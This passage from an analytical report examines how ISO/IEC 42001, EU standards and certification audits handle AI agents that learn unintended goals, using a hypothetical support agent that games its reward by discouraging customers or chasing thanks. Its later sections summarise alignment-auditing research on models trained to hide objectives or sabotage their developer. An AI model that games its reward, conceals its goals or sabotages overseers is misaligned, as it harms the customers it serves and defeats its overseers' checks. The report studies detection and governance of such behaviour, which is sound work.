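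Some of that detail is coming in other standards. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes testing techniques for AI systems and matches testing processes to the verification and validation stages of the life cycle. ISO lists a revision of ISO/IEC 25058, which contains measures for evaluating the quality of AI systems. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 clarified the scope of ISO/IEC 24970, a planned standard on logging that will include requirements for structuring event records.

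Other parts will take longer. The 2025 business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 puts a standard on testing machine-learning systems without continuous learning on a 36-month roadmap. The plan lists a specification for systems that do learn continuously under "5 years+", so a retailer whose agent retrains itself every week may wait years for one.

The reply is right about the division of labour but only partly answers the complaint. The comparison with Annex A under clause 6.1.3 b) can't reveal the need for a control that Annex A lacks. Clause 6.1.3 d) covers the controls needed to carry out the organization's chosen risk treatments, so it helps only if someone has already recognized the risk. Technical standards have a similar limit, because the retailer could apply excellent testing techniques to the wrong measure, the number of closed tickets.

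### An illustrative added control

A retailer that did recognize the risk could write its own control. The one below is an illustration and doesn't come from any standard. The retailer might call it R.1, "Reward and behaviour of the support agent":

- Before training, the engineers record the exact reward, the result it stands for, and every way they can think of to earn the reward without achieving the result. The head of customer support has to approve this record.
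- During a two-week trial, employees phone 200 customers, chosen at random from everyone who used the agent, and ask whether the problem is gone. They call a week after the conversation, and the engineers may not use the answers in training.
- Support staff who didn't train the agent write 100 test tickets on which the proxy and the result diverge. On 50, a tedious repair will work but the customer is ready to give up. On the other 50, the right answer is unwelcome. The staff write new tickets for every release.
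- The retailer releases the agent only if at least 150 of the 200 customers confirm a solution and the agent handles at least 40 of each set of 50 test tickets correctly.

The threshold is 150 of 200 customers, or 75%. It is lower than the 85% in the AI objective because the agent can improve after release. The discouraging agent solves 60% of problems, so about 120 customers would confirm a solution, and it would almost never reach 150 by chance. The honest agent would average 160 confirmed solutions and miss the threshold by chance in about one trial in thirty.

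The thanks-seeking agent would do very well on the phone calls, with about 196 confirmations. But it would fail on the test tickets with unwelcome answers if it gave most of those customers a cheerful temporary fix. The retailer therefore needs both the calls and the test tickets.

At five minutes each, 200 calls take about 17 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a large retailer, though writing good test tickets could take longer. A shop with three employees might reasonably settle for 30 calls and accept more uncertainty.

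A more serious weakness of R.1 is that somebody has to guess where the proxy and the result will diverge. The support staff would write tickets with unwelcome answers because they already suspected that the agent might be seeking thanks. An agent that had learned to steer customers towards the retailer's own spare parts might pass every test. If the engineers kept retraining the agent until it passed, the test score would become another proxy, even with new tickets each time.

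### What the statement of applicability leaves out

Once the retailer decides that R.1 is necessary, it must list the control in its statement of applicability and justify including it. Clause 6.1.3 also requires designated managers to approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. If R.1 is part of how the retailer operates its management system, clause 8.1 requires the retailer to implement the control and monitor whether it works.

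The retailer could instead treat the same phone calls and test tickets as its way of following the guidance in B.6.2.4. It would then have much less to explain if it stopped using them, because B.1 lets organizations leave their choices about guidance out of the statement.

Suppose two retailers both list A.6.2.3 and A.6.2.4 as included in their statements of applicability. One records its reward and tests its agent with unwelcome answers, while the other records its learning algorithm and counts closed tickets. Their statements could be identical, and both could conform to the standard. A customer comparing the statements could not tell which retailer had looked for a bad reward or an unwanted goal.

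This freedom is reasonable because Annex B gives guidance on 38 controls for organizations of every size and, according to B.1, the guidance won't suit every situation. A florist that uses a small model to predict how many roses to order shouldn't have to document why it didn't consider interoperability. Clause 6.1.3 e) still requires organizations to consider the guidance.

B.1 also has a limited effect on these two failures. Even if it required a reason for every omission, the retailer wouldn't have to explain why its design document left out the reward, because no item in Annex B names the reward. Such a requirement would have more effect on items the annex already lists, such as the interdependences between metrics. A retailer that had to explain why it never compared closed tickets with returns might find it easier to make the comparison.

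### Whether a revision is coming

No revision of ISO/IEC 42001 appears to be under way. The edition that ISO (2023) published is still the first.

The business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists assessing possible revisions to foundational standards, which include ISO/IEC 42001, under both "36-month" and "5 years+". Neither entry names ISO/IEC 42001 or its controls, so there is no sign yet that the committee intends to add the reward to B.6.2.3 or reword "its goals".

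A companion document could address these points sooner. ISO has registered a project to provide guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 and on the competencies of people who work on AI management systems. The project was still at an early stage in June 2026, and its summary doesn't mention training objectives. But the guidance could recommend recording the reward alongside the learning algorithm without any change to the standard.

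## How the risk assessment treats a goal nobody set

The retailer would write a control like R.1 only if somebody had already recognized the risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments in which that could happen. The AI risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 covers risks connected with the organization's AI objectives, and the AI system impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 covers effects on people. Neither clause mentions learned goals, but either assessment could lead the retailer to add one to its risk register, its list of identified risks.

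### Three definitions of risk

Clause 3.7 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". In its notes, an effect is a deviation from the expected, whether good or bad, and uncertainty includes missing information about an event, its consequences or its likelihood. A learned goal fits this definition well, whether or not anyone set it, because the retailer doesn't know what its agent is pursuing and the agent's results may deviate from what the retailer expects.

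ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, adds "on objectives" to the definition of risk. ISO/IEC 23894, the ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk, uses this longer definition and describes how an organization manages the effects of uncertainty "on its objectives". Under this definition, a learned goal that affected none of the retailer's objectives wouldn't be a risk, however badly it affected customers.

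Product-safety standards take a third approach, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition excludes positive effects and doesn't depend on anyone's objectives. Note 5 to clause 6.1.1 allows the retailer to adopt this definition if it suits the context.

The choice affects what the retailer writes down. Suppose the discouraging agent handles 10,000 tickets and keeps 9,000 closed, while the honest agent would keep 8,000 closed. If each reopened ticket costs €12 in staff time, discouraging customers saves the retailer €12,000. But the discouraging agent solves 2,000 fewer problems, and if each unsolved problem costs a customer €40, customers lose €80,000.

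If the retailer's objectives are low costs and closed tickets, this is a favourable deviation under the ISO 31000 definition. Clause 3.7 is broad enough to include both sums. A definition based on harm would exclude the €12,000, but would include the €80,000 if the retailer treated a lost repair as harm.

The committee knew that "risk" had more than one meaning. ISO/IEC 23894, published ten months before ISO/IEC 42001, warns that standards define the word in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion. Note 5 deals with the same problem.

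### Risks that aid or prevent AI objectives

Under clause 6.1.2, the organization defines a risk assessment process that is in line with its AI policy and AI objectives. The process has to:

- identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives" (c)
- assess the potential consequences of those risks for the organization, individuals and societies, their likelihood where applicable, and their level (d)
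- compare the results with the organization's own risk criteria and decide which risks to treat first (e).

Clause 3.7 defines risk without the words "on objectives", but 6.1.2 c) ties the identification of risks to the organization's AI objectives. 6.1.2 d) then covers the consequences "if the identified risks were to materialize". On a strict reading, the retailer assesses harm to customers only after it has found a risk that affects one of its AI objectives.

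The text better supports a broader reading. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organization to determine which risks it needs to address to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", without limiting these to effects on AI objectives. The organization must also consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. Still, an employee whose form has a column headed "AI objective affected" would probably follow the narrow reading and leave out any risk with no objective to enter there.

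### A learned goal that helps the retailer meet its target

The discouraging agent is a hard case because it improves the retailer's figures. It keeps 90% of tickets closed, which helps the retailer meet its 85% target as measured, but it solves only 60% of customers' problems, so it prevents the retailer from achieving the objective as written.

Clause 6.1.2 c) covers both possibilities because it includes risks that "aid" an objective. A risk can aid an objective because the definition of risk includes good deviations from what is expected. Once the retailer has identified the agent's behaviour as such a risk, 6.1.2 d) requires it to assess the consequences for customers.

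The risk is hard to notice, since a manager who sees a reported 90% has little reason to look for one. Clause 6.1.2 b) requires a process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" each time. If the retailer judges the risk every quarter from the number of closed tickets, the results will be consistent and comparable but not valid.

The thanks-seeking agent hardly affects the target, because it still solves about 96% of all problems when thermostats make up 5% of tickets. But it leaves 175 customers without heating for every 10,000 tickets. An assessor who looked only at the AI objective would rate this risk as low.

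### Effects on people

The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 doesn't depend on AI objectives. The retailer must determine how the agent's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must consider the technical and social context, which for thermostats could include winter weather and customers with small children. It must document the result.

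The effects of a learned goal belong under deployment or intended use, not misuse, because customers are using the agent as the retailer meant them to. A retailer could easily miss these effects if its assessment focused mostly on fraudsters and people who try to trick the agent into swearing.

Even a careful impact assessment can leave out losses to the retailer. Suppose another agent learned to get thanks by granting refunds that the returns policy doesn't allow. Its customers would be happy, so asking who might be hurt wouldn't reveal the problem. The retailer would find it by considering its financial objectives.

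The two assessments could lead to different register entries for the discouraging agent:

| | Entry based on AI objectives (6.1.2 c) | Entry based on effects on people (6.1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | The agent keeps tickets closed without solving the problem | The agent tells customers that a repairable appliance is beyond repair |
| Main consequence | The retailer reports 90% against its 85% target, but solves only 60% of problems | For every 10,000 tickets, 2,000 customers lose a repair that an honest agent would have achieved |
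| Likely response | Change how the retailer measures solved problems | Have a person check before the agent gives up on a repair |
| What the entry could miss | Harm that hardly changes the result, such as 175 cold houses | The reason for the agent's behaviour, and losses that only the retailer bears |

Neither response changes the reward. A better measure would show the retailer the failure, but the agent would continue to discourage customers. If a person checked, fewer customers would lose a repair, but the next round of training would reinforce the same behaviour. Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4 require the retailer to assess consequences but not to record a cause.

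A more useful entry would state the cause and both effects, so that an engineer would know what to change: "Because we reward closed tickets, the agent may learn to discourage customers. Our reported result would rise while customers went without repairs."

### What happens after the retailer records the goal

Recording a learned goal doesn't oblige the retailer to remove it. The retailer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under clause 6.1.1, and its managers can accept whatever risk remains after treatment under 6.1.3. Suppose it accepts any risk that seriously affects fewer than 2% of customers. The 175 cold houses are 1.75% of 10,000 tickets, so the retailer could keep the thanks-seeking agent in service unchanged. But they are 35% of the customers who asked about thermostats, so the risk would exceed the 2% limit if the retailer counted only those customers.

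The entry in the register should at least be reflected in the statement of applicability, which, under Note 2 to clause 3.26, must reflect every identified risk and the controls that address it. This could distinguish the two retailers whose statements would otherwise list the same controls, but only if one of them had identified the risk.

### The objectives and risk sources in Annex C

Annex C contains the standard's only list of possible causes, alongside its list of possible objectives. Both lists could help an assessor who doesn't know where to start. If the retailer adopts one of the objectives, anything that prevents it from achieving that objective falls under 6.1.2 c).

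Safety (C.2.9) would be the most useful of the eleven objectives for assessing the thanks-seeking agent. It concerns the expectation that a system won't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, so a retailer with this objective would have to take the cold houses seriously.

Robustness (C.2.8) would also help, because it concerns whether a system performs as well on new data as on its training data. It would help identify the thanks-seeking agent, which does much worse on thermostats, but the discouraging agent would look robust because its share of closed tickets hardly changes.

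Some of the other objectives could reveal part of a problem. Transparency and explainability (C.2.11) includes explaining the important factors behind a system's results, which could lead someone to ask why the agent gives up on so many repairs. Fairness (C.2.5) could matter if the agent discouraged some groups of customers more than others. The objective on training and test data (C.2.3) refers to verifying "intended behaviour". Environmental impact (C.2.4) might lead someone to count the repairable kettles that customers throw away.

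Accountability, AI expertise and maintainability would mostly help the retailer respond after it found the problem. Privacy and security have little to do with either agent.

The seven risk sources are closer to what an assessor needs, since they describe where a problem could come from:

| Risk source | Whether it leads to the bad reward or the learned goal |
|---|---|
| C.3.1, complexity of environment | Possibly, because thermostats give the agent a wider range of situations |
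| C.3.2, lack of transparency and explainability | Possibly, if a supplier can't explain what it rewarded or what the agent learned |
| C.3.3, level of automation | Not directly, but either failure affects more customers when nobody checks the replies |
| C.3.4, machine learning | Only if someone sees the problem as one of data |
| C.3.5, system hardware | No |
| C.3.6, system life cycle | Yes for the bad reward, if "flaws in design" include it |
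| C.3.7, technology readiness | Possibly, through unknown "system limitations and boundary conditions" |

An engineer would look first at the entry on machine learning (C.3.4). It describes two sources of risk, the quality of the data and how they are collected, and gives data poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with the training data, as an example. An engineer who checked the thanks-seeking agent's tickets would find no errors or tampering, only that thanks and solved problems nearly always occurred together.

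An engineer could reasonably argue that data with this pattern are of poor quality for the purpose because they don't distinguish between the two goals, but only if the engineer had already thought of both. The entry doesn't help with the discouraging agent, since better data would not have corrected its reward.

Annex C isn't meant to be exhaustive, and C.1 lets the organization decide which objectives and risk sources are relevant. The retailer can therefore add "the reward favours something other than solved problems" as its own risk source. Because the annex is informative, the retailer can also leave it out of its assessment.

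### Other ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk

Annex C refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for more detail on the objectives and risk sources it lists. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists the headings of that guidance, which are the same eleven objectives and seven risk sources. None of the headings refers to rewards or to a system's goals, so an assessor who used them as a checklist would have the same gap to fill.

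ISO and IEC have also published more specialized documents, including ISO/IEC 42005 on AI system impact assessment, ISO/IEC TR 24028 on trustworthiness and ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety. The retailer could take further risk sources from these, but it can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without consulting them, whatever they contain about rewards. The only normative reference in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition is the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and the bibliography includes ISO/IEC 23894 but none of these three documents.

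### Misalignment as a risk source in the EU code of practice

A list of risk sources can include what a model tends to pursue. One official European document, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (10 July 2025), already has such a list. The chapter is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which is roughly risk from the most advanced models that could significantly affect the whole EU market.

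The chapter divides risk sources into a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances and setting, such as access to tools or the number of users. Propensities are inclinations or tendencies to show certain behaviours or patterns, so a learned goal could be one. Three of the ten listed propensities are particularly relevant:

- "misalignment with human intent"
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
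- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking".

The thanks-seeking agent's behaviour fits the first description well, since its developers intended it to solve problems. "Goal-pursuing" is harder to apply because any competent agent pursues a goal in some sense. The drafters put the term in quotation marks and didn't define it in the glossary, but they placed it beside resistance and power-seeking, which suggests they meant models that hold on to a goal when people try to change it. Nothing indicates that the agent does this.

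The code also lists misalignment as one possible origin of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the glossary, "objectives", which a company's managers set, are easy to tell apart from "goals", which appear in the definition of deception as something a model's behaviour might achieve.

The code's standard for testing would also have helped the retailer. Tests should have "external validity", meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can show this partly by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. If the retailer had done this once it planned to sell thermostats, it would have had to record that its test set contained no tickets about them.

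But the code doesn't solve the retailer's problem. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. If the retailer built its agent on one of these models, the provider might have tested the model for misalignment, but the retailer's own training could still have introduced the goal of obtaining thanks. A few hundred cold houses would also be far too small a harm to count as a systemic risk.

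The lists don't include a badly chosen training reward either. They describe what a model might tend to do rather than how it came to do it. An assessor could use them to record the thanks-seeking agent's goal, but would need to look at the training to explain that goal.

### The Joint Research Centre's criticism

In the 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, criticize international AI standards for tending to protect the objectives of organizations that use AI. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which the researchers consider a fundamentally different task. The brief doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's official position.

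The Commission had already made a similar comparison in public. In *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, Evas (2024) contrasted the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, with definitions based on the effect of uncertainty. Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC, who presented alongside Evas, named ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as examples of standards that don't match the Act. His reasons included their objectives, their definition of risk, and their focus on organizations rather than products.

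The criticism is too broad as a description of ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 6.1.2 d) requires an organization to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. Clause 6.1.4 is entirely about people, and Note 5 to clause 6.1.1 allows the retailer to use a definition of risk close to the Act's. The discouraging agent's 2,000 lost repairs belong in both assessments, even though the retailer gets a better result.

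The criticism applies more strongly to what the retailer does with these findings. The retailer chooses the AI objectives that guide the search for risks, sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and approves whatever risk remains. Clause 6.1.4 requires it only to "consider" the effects on people when it assesses its risks. A retailer could follow every step honestly and still decide that its own savings were worth more than its customers' repairs.

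The Act also ranks the responses to risks from high-risk systems, which are those that could significantly harm health, safety or fundamental rights. As Evas explained, the provider must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design and development as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures for what remains, and give users information and training. This order would put correcting the discouraging agent's reward ahead of a warning that the agent sometimes gives up too early. Clause 6.1.3 a) only requires the retailer to "select appropriate AI risk treatment options", so a warning might satisfy it.

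Soler Garrido's point about products matters more for a learned goal than his point about definitions, because finding such a goal means examining the trained system. The Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. A provider could still choose closed tickets as the metric and pass, though a regulator would have grounds to argue that this metric doesn't suit a system meant to answer support requests.

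An earlier JRC paper, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), found that international standards already partly covered the Act's requirements. The later JRC brief recognizes that ISO/IEC 42001 contains relevant technical and organizational clauses, and suggests that a European standard on quality management could refer to them.

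### The European standards meant to fill the gap

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing their own standards for the Act. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, declined to develop the risk management standard with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* says that this standard supports Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, and that a separate one on quality management supports Article 17.

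The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Its text, available in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, directly addresses the JRC's complaint by stating that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The goal of obtaining thanks could therefore count as a hazard whether or not it affected the retailer's AI objectives. The draft also requires the provider to identify its system's risk-related characteristics, and a learned goal could reasonably be one of them.

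But the draft's definition of harm is narrower than the consequences in ISO/IEC 42001. It covers damage to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, and damage to property only where it could lead to one of those. A night without heating could damage someone's health. A lost kettle repair probably wouldn't count as harm, although once the retailer had identified the risk, it would have to consider the loss under clause 6.1.2 d) as a consequence for an individual. An assessor using only prEN 18228 might therefore record the thanks-seeking agent as a risk and leave out the discouraging one.

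The draft also resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in its treatment of acceptable risk. Its scope clause, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. "Objective" here is an adjective meaning impartial, not a noun meaning a goal.

CEN submitted prEN 18228 to its members for comment in May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German consultation as running from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Publication could take less time than usual, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation has a positive result. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, any comments would go into the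 next version, so a suggestion to add learned goals to the hazards might not affect the first edition.

The quality management standard is further along. The formal vote on the draft, prEN 18286, closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 12 July as the adoption date and 14 October 2026 as the date when EN 18286 becomes applicable as a harmonized standard, following a Commission decision. Providers that follow a harmonized standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

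EN 18286 is mainly for organizations that supply high-risk AI systems, according to StandICT's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The retailer's support agent is unlikely to be high-risk, since Evas gave chatbots as an example of systems with lighter transparency duties. The retailer could still use prEN 18228's definition of a hazard in its ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessment, and add a column to its risk register for goals the agent might have learned to pursue.

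## What a certification audit examines and what a test for hidden objectives examines

If the retailer applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an outside auditor will probably read its risk register, including any column for goals the support agent might have learned. The auditor checks how the retailer manages its AI work. AI researchers do a different kind of audit, called an alignment audit, in which they investigate a trained model for goals or tendencies that its developers didn't intend. The retailer could pass a certification audit without an alignment audit.

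### Who carries out a certification audit

Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the retailer to audit itself at planned intervals, to check whether its management system meets the standard's requirements and its own, and whether it implements the system effectively. These audits must be objective and impartial, so the engineer who wrote the agent's reward shouldn't audit the records about it.

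To get a certificate, the retailer needs an audit by a certification body, which IEC (2025) classifies as a third party. Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to ensure that certification bodies have the competence and rigour to assess organizations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems.

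National accreditation boards check the certification bodies. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, sets out requirements from both standards clause by clause. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and spent at least one year on work involving AI. The team as a whole must know about algorithms and machine learning. This team could understand a reward formula, but the competence requirements don't include investigating what a model has learned to pursue.

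ISO/IEC 42006 also bars a certification body from consulting for its client on AI management, carrying out the client's internal audits, or recommending specific solutions for AI systems. An auditor who noticed that customers were giving up could point this out, but couldn't tell the retailer to reward confirmed solutions instead of closed tickets.

### From application to surveillance visits

The audit starts with its scope. The retailer might want a certificate for customer support only, leaving out the model that sets its prices. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects that scope. The body also identifies the retailer's roles, since a company that trains its own agent has to demonstrate more than one that buys an agent.

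Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the retailer needs to withhold any confidential information. ISO/IEC 42006 lists source code and raw data as examples. If the body decides it can't audit the management system adequately without this information, the audit can't take place until the retailer arranges access. An auditor might therefore see the reward formula, which is in the training code, but the rule doesn't require anyone to read it.

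The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mostly review documents, which helps them choose the evidence to examine in stage 2. For the support agent, they might read the AI policy, the AI objective, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. In stage 2, they could interview the head of customer support, watch an employee produce the monthly figures and examine a sample of tickets.

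Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1* (2017), an identical national edition of the general standard, lists the steps of an audit in order. The auditors hold an opening meeting, obtain and verify information, record their findings and prepare conclusions. They then hold a closing meeting and write a report. Any nonconformities require further steps to analyse the causes and check that the corrections work. The certification body then decides whether to grant the certificate.

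A certification cycle normally lasts three years. According to NABCB, the certification body makes surveillance visits in the first and second years, with the first no more than 12 months after the certification decision, and carries out a recertification audit in the third. If the retailer retrained its agent every week, it could deploy about 50 new versions between visits.

The retailer must tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard, such as major changes to its processes. Selling thermostats might count as a change in the scope of operations, but ordinary retraining probably wouldn't.

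### What an auditor would accept as evidence of an AI objective

The retailer could show that it has set an AI objective by producing the written target of solving 85% of problems, the AI policy the target follows from, and the email telling the support team about it. It could show that it monitors the objective by producing the monthly results, the database query used to calculate them, and the minutes of a management review that discussed them. Clause 9.1 requires documented evidence of monitoring, and clause 9.3 requires documented evidence of management reviews.

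An auditor might then choose 20 tickets that the discouraging agent had closed and check that they stayed closed for seven days. All 20 would pass if the retailer had counted correctly. But the agent talks 30 customers out of reopening their tickets for every 60 problems it solves, so about seven of the 20 customers would have given up. Comparing dates would not reveal this, but an auditor who also read the conversations might notice how often the agent declared a product beyond repair.

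Under ISO/IEC 42006, one aim of the audit is to determine that the organization's objectives for its management system "have been achieved", which gives the auditor a reason to examine more than documents. This sounds stricter than clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't require an organization to achieve its AI objectives. The wording of ISO/IEC 17021-1 is more cautious, since it has the auditor determine whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its objectives.

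The best way to reconcile these texts is to say that the auditor has to examine the result, but a missed target is not automatically a nonconformity. The auditor still judges the retailer against ISO/IEC 42001. A result of 79% should therefore lead the auditor to ask what the retailer did next. A result of 87% might lead to no questions, unless the auditor asked whether "achieved" referred to solved problems or closed tickets.

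### Why the certificate doesn't cover the model

The certificate identifies the organization, the scope and the version of the statement of applicability that the audit used. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it doesn't authorize labelling products, processes or services. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the retailer can't put the certification mark on a product or use it in any other way that could suggest product conformity.

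These rules help the shop that is choosing between support agents. If a supplier's brochure called an agent "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", the shop could complain to the certification body, which must act against misleading references to certification. A brochure that accurately said that the supplier "documents and monitors its AI objectives" would be harder to challenge, even if readers misunderstood it.

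The same rules require a certification body to tell anyone who asks the status and scope of an AI developer's certificate, along with the developer's name and location. In exceptional cases, such as for security reasons, the developer can ask to limit access to this information. A certificate for running a chat service might leave out the teams that train new models or test them before release. A buyer would learn more by asking the developer for the statement of applicability named on the certificate, but even then might not learn whether anyone had looked for learned goals.

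### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes an experiment on whether people can find a goal that a model has learned to conceal. In the researchers' "auditing game", one team trains a model with a known problem and other teams try to discover it. Because the problem is known, the researchers can check the auditors' answers, which a company examining its own model normally can't do.

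The hidden objective was a form of reward hacking. Marks and colleagues also used adversarial training to make the model conceal it when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

Some of the methods from this experiment avoid asking the model directly. In user persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, an auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model trained to hide something as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user. Auditors can also remove the chat format and have the model continue plain text.

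Other methods use the training data or the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes automated agents that later played the same game, relying mainly on interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a model, and semantic search, which finds training data by meaning. The retailer could use semantic search to look for tickets in which a customer was grateful but still had a broken appliance. Finding very few would suggest that the retailer's agent had little chance to learn the difference between gratitude and a solution.

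Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Marks and colleagues also gave the model its objective deliberately, whereas the support agent picked up its goal by accident. An accidental goal might be easier to find because nobody has trained the agent to hide it, or harder because it has no clear boundary.

### Automated audits and their mistakes

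People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have since built AI agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. In the July 2025 work, an investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to stick to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

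These figures may be too high for other models, because the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game. They built a second agent that writes tests for a behaviour someone has already specified. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The second agent's task is closer to writing test tickets for the thanks-seeking agent once somebody suspects the problem.

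*AuditBench* covers more cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users or deferring to them when they are wrong. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examined each of them 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tools or target | Share of runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
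| Chat plus text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat plus "honesty steering", which alters internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
| Easiest group of models, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Some tools also produced false leads. Under honesty steering, models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator spent time on these confessions.

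Sheshadri and colleagues found that the three best tools in their tests didn't need access to the model's internals, which helps a retailer that buys its agent. But they cite earlier work in which outside access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The right tool therefore depends on the problem, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. The thanks-seeking agent might be one of the harder cases, since it behaves well in most conversations. Newer investigator models may well do better than Haiku 4.5, but newer target models could be harder to audit.

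Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing its models. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it from auditors, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to review the results.

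The auditor identified all five correctly. It put the probability that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and the probability for each benign model below 50%. One benign model raised suspicion by giving a false report while monitoring another system, but the auditor couldn't find other clear examples.

The automated agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when it combined thousands of results. Similarly, the retailer can miss a 65% success rate for thermostats if it looks only at the overall rate of 96%. Treutlein and colleagues leave subtler sabotage, and models trained to conceal it, for further work.

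### The two audits compared

| | Certification audit | Alignment audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The organization's management system | A trained model |
| Criteria | ISO/IEC 42001 and the organization's own documented processes | What the developers intended, sometimes with no written threshold |
| Evidence | Policies, records, interviews and samples of work | Conversations, training data and internal activity |
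| Access | Documents and staff, and possibly source code and raw data | The ability to send prompts, sometimes with training data and the model's parameters |
| Result | A decision on a certificate, normally for a three-year cycle | Findings about the tested version, with some uncertainty |

### Whether an alignment audit could support certification

Clause 9.1 lets the retailer decide what to monitor, so the retailer could choose to monitor what its agent pursues. It could use an alignment audit as the method and keep the report as evidence. If it had adopted its own control, R.1, it would also have phone calls and test tickets to show. The certification auditor would check that the retailer had done this work and responded to the results, but wouldn't need to question the agent.

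The method would have to give "valid results", where applicable. The retailer could help demonstrate this with an auditing game, in which it trains a copy of its agent to seek thanks, mixes it with ordinary versions, and sees whether its investigators identify the right one. This would be much better evidence than a supplier's assurance that its audit tool works, although the game would cover only goals the retailer had thought of.

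A certification auditor probably couldn't insist on any of this if the retailer hadn't chosen it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require an alignment audit, and ISO/IEC 42006 only permits a certification body to compare controls beyond Annex A. But if the retailer had recorded a learned goal as a serious risk in its risk assessment and then done nothing to treat or accept it, the auditor would have a requirement to cite.

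Some people would object that inferred goals are too uncertain for a pass or fail finding. The numbers support them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agents have an unwanted goal, and that an audit finds it in 58% of those agents but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. The first two columns below give the number of agents in each group:

| | Unwanted goal | No unwanted goal | Share with an unwanted goal |
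|---|---|---|---|
| Audit raises an alarm | 29 | 95 | 23% |
| Audit raises no alarm | 21 | 855 | 2.4% |

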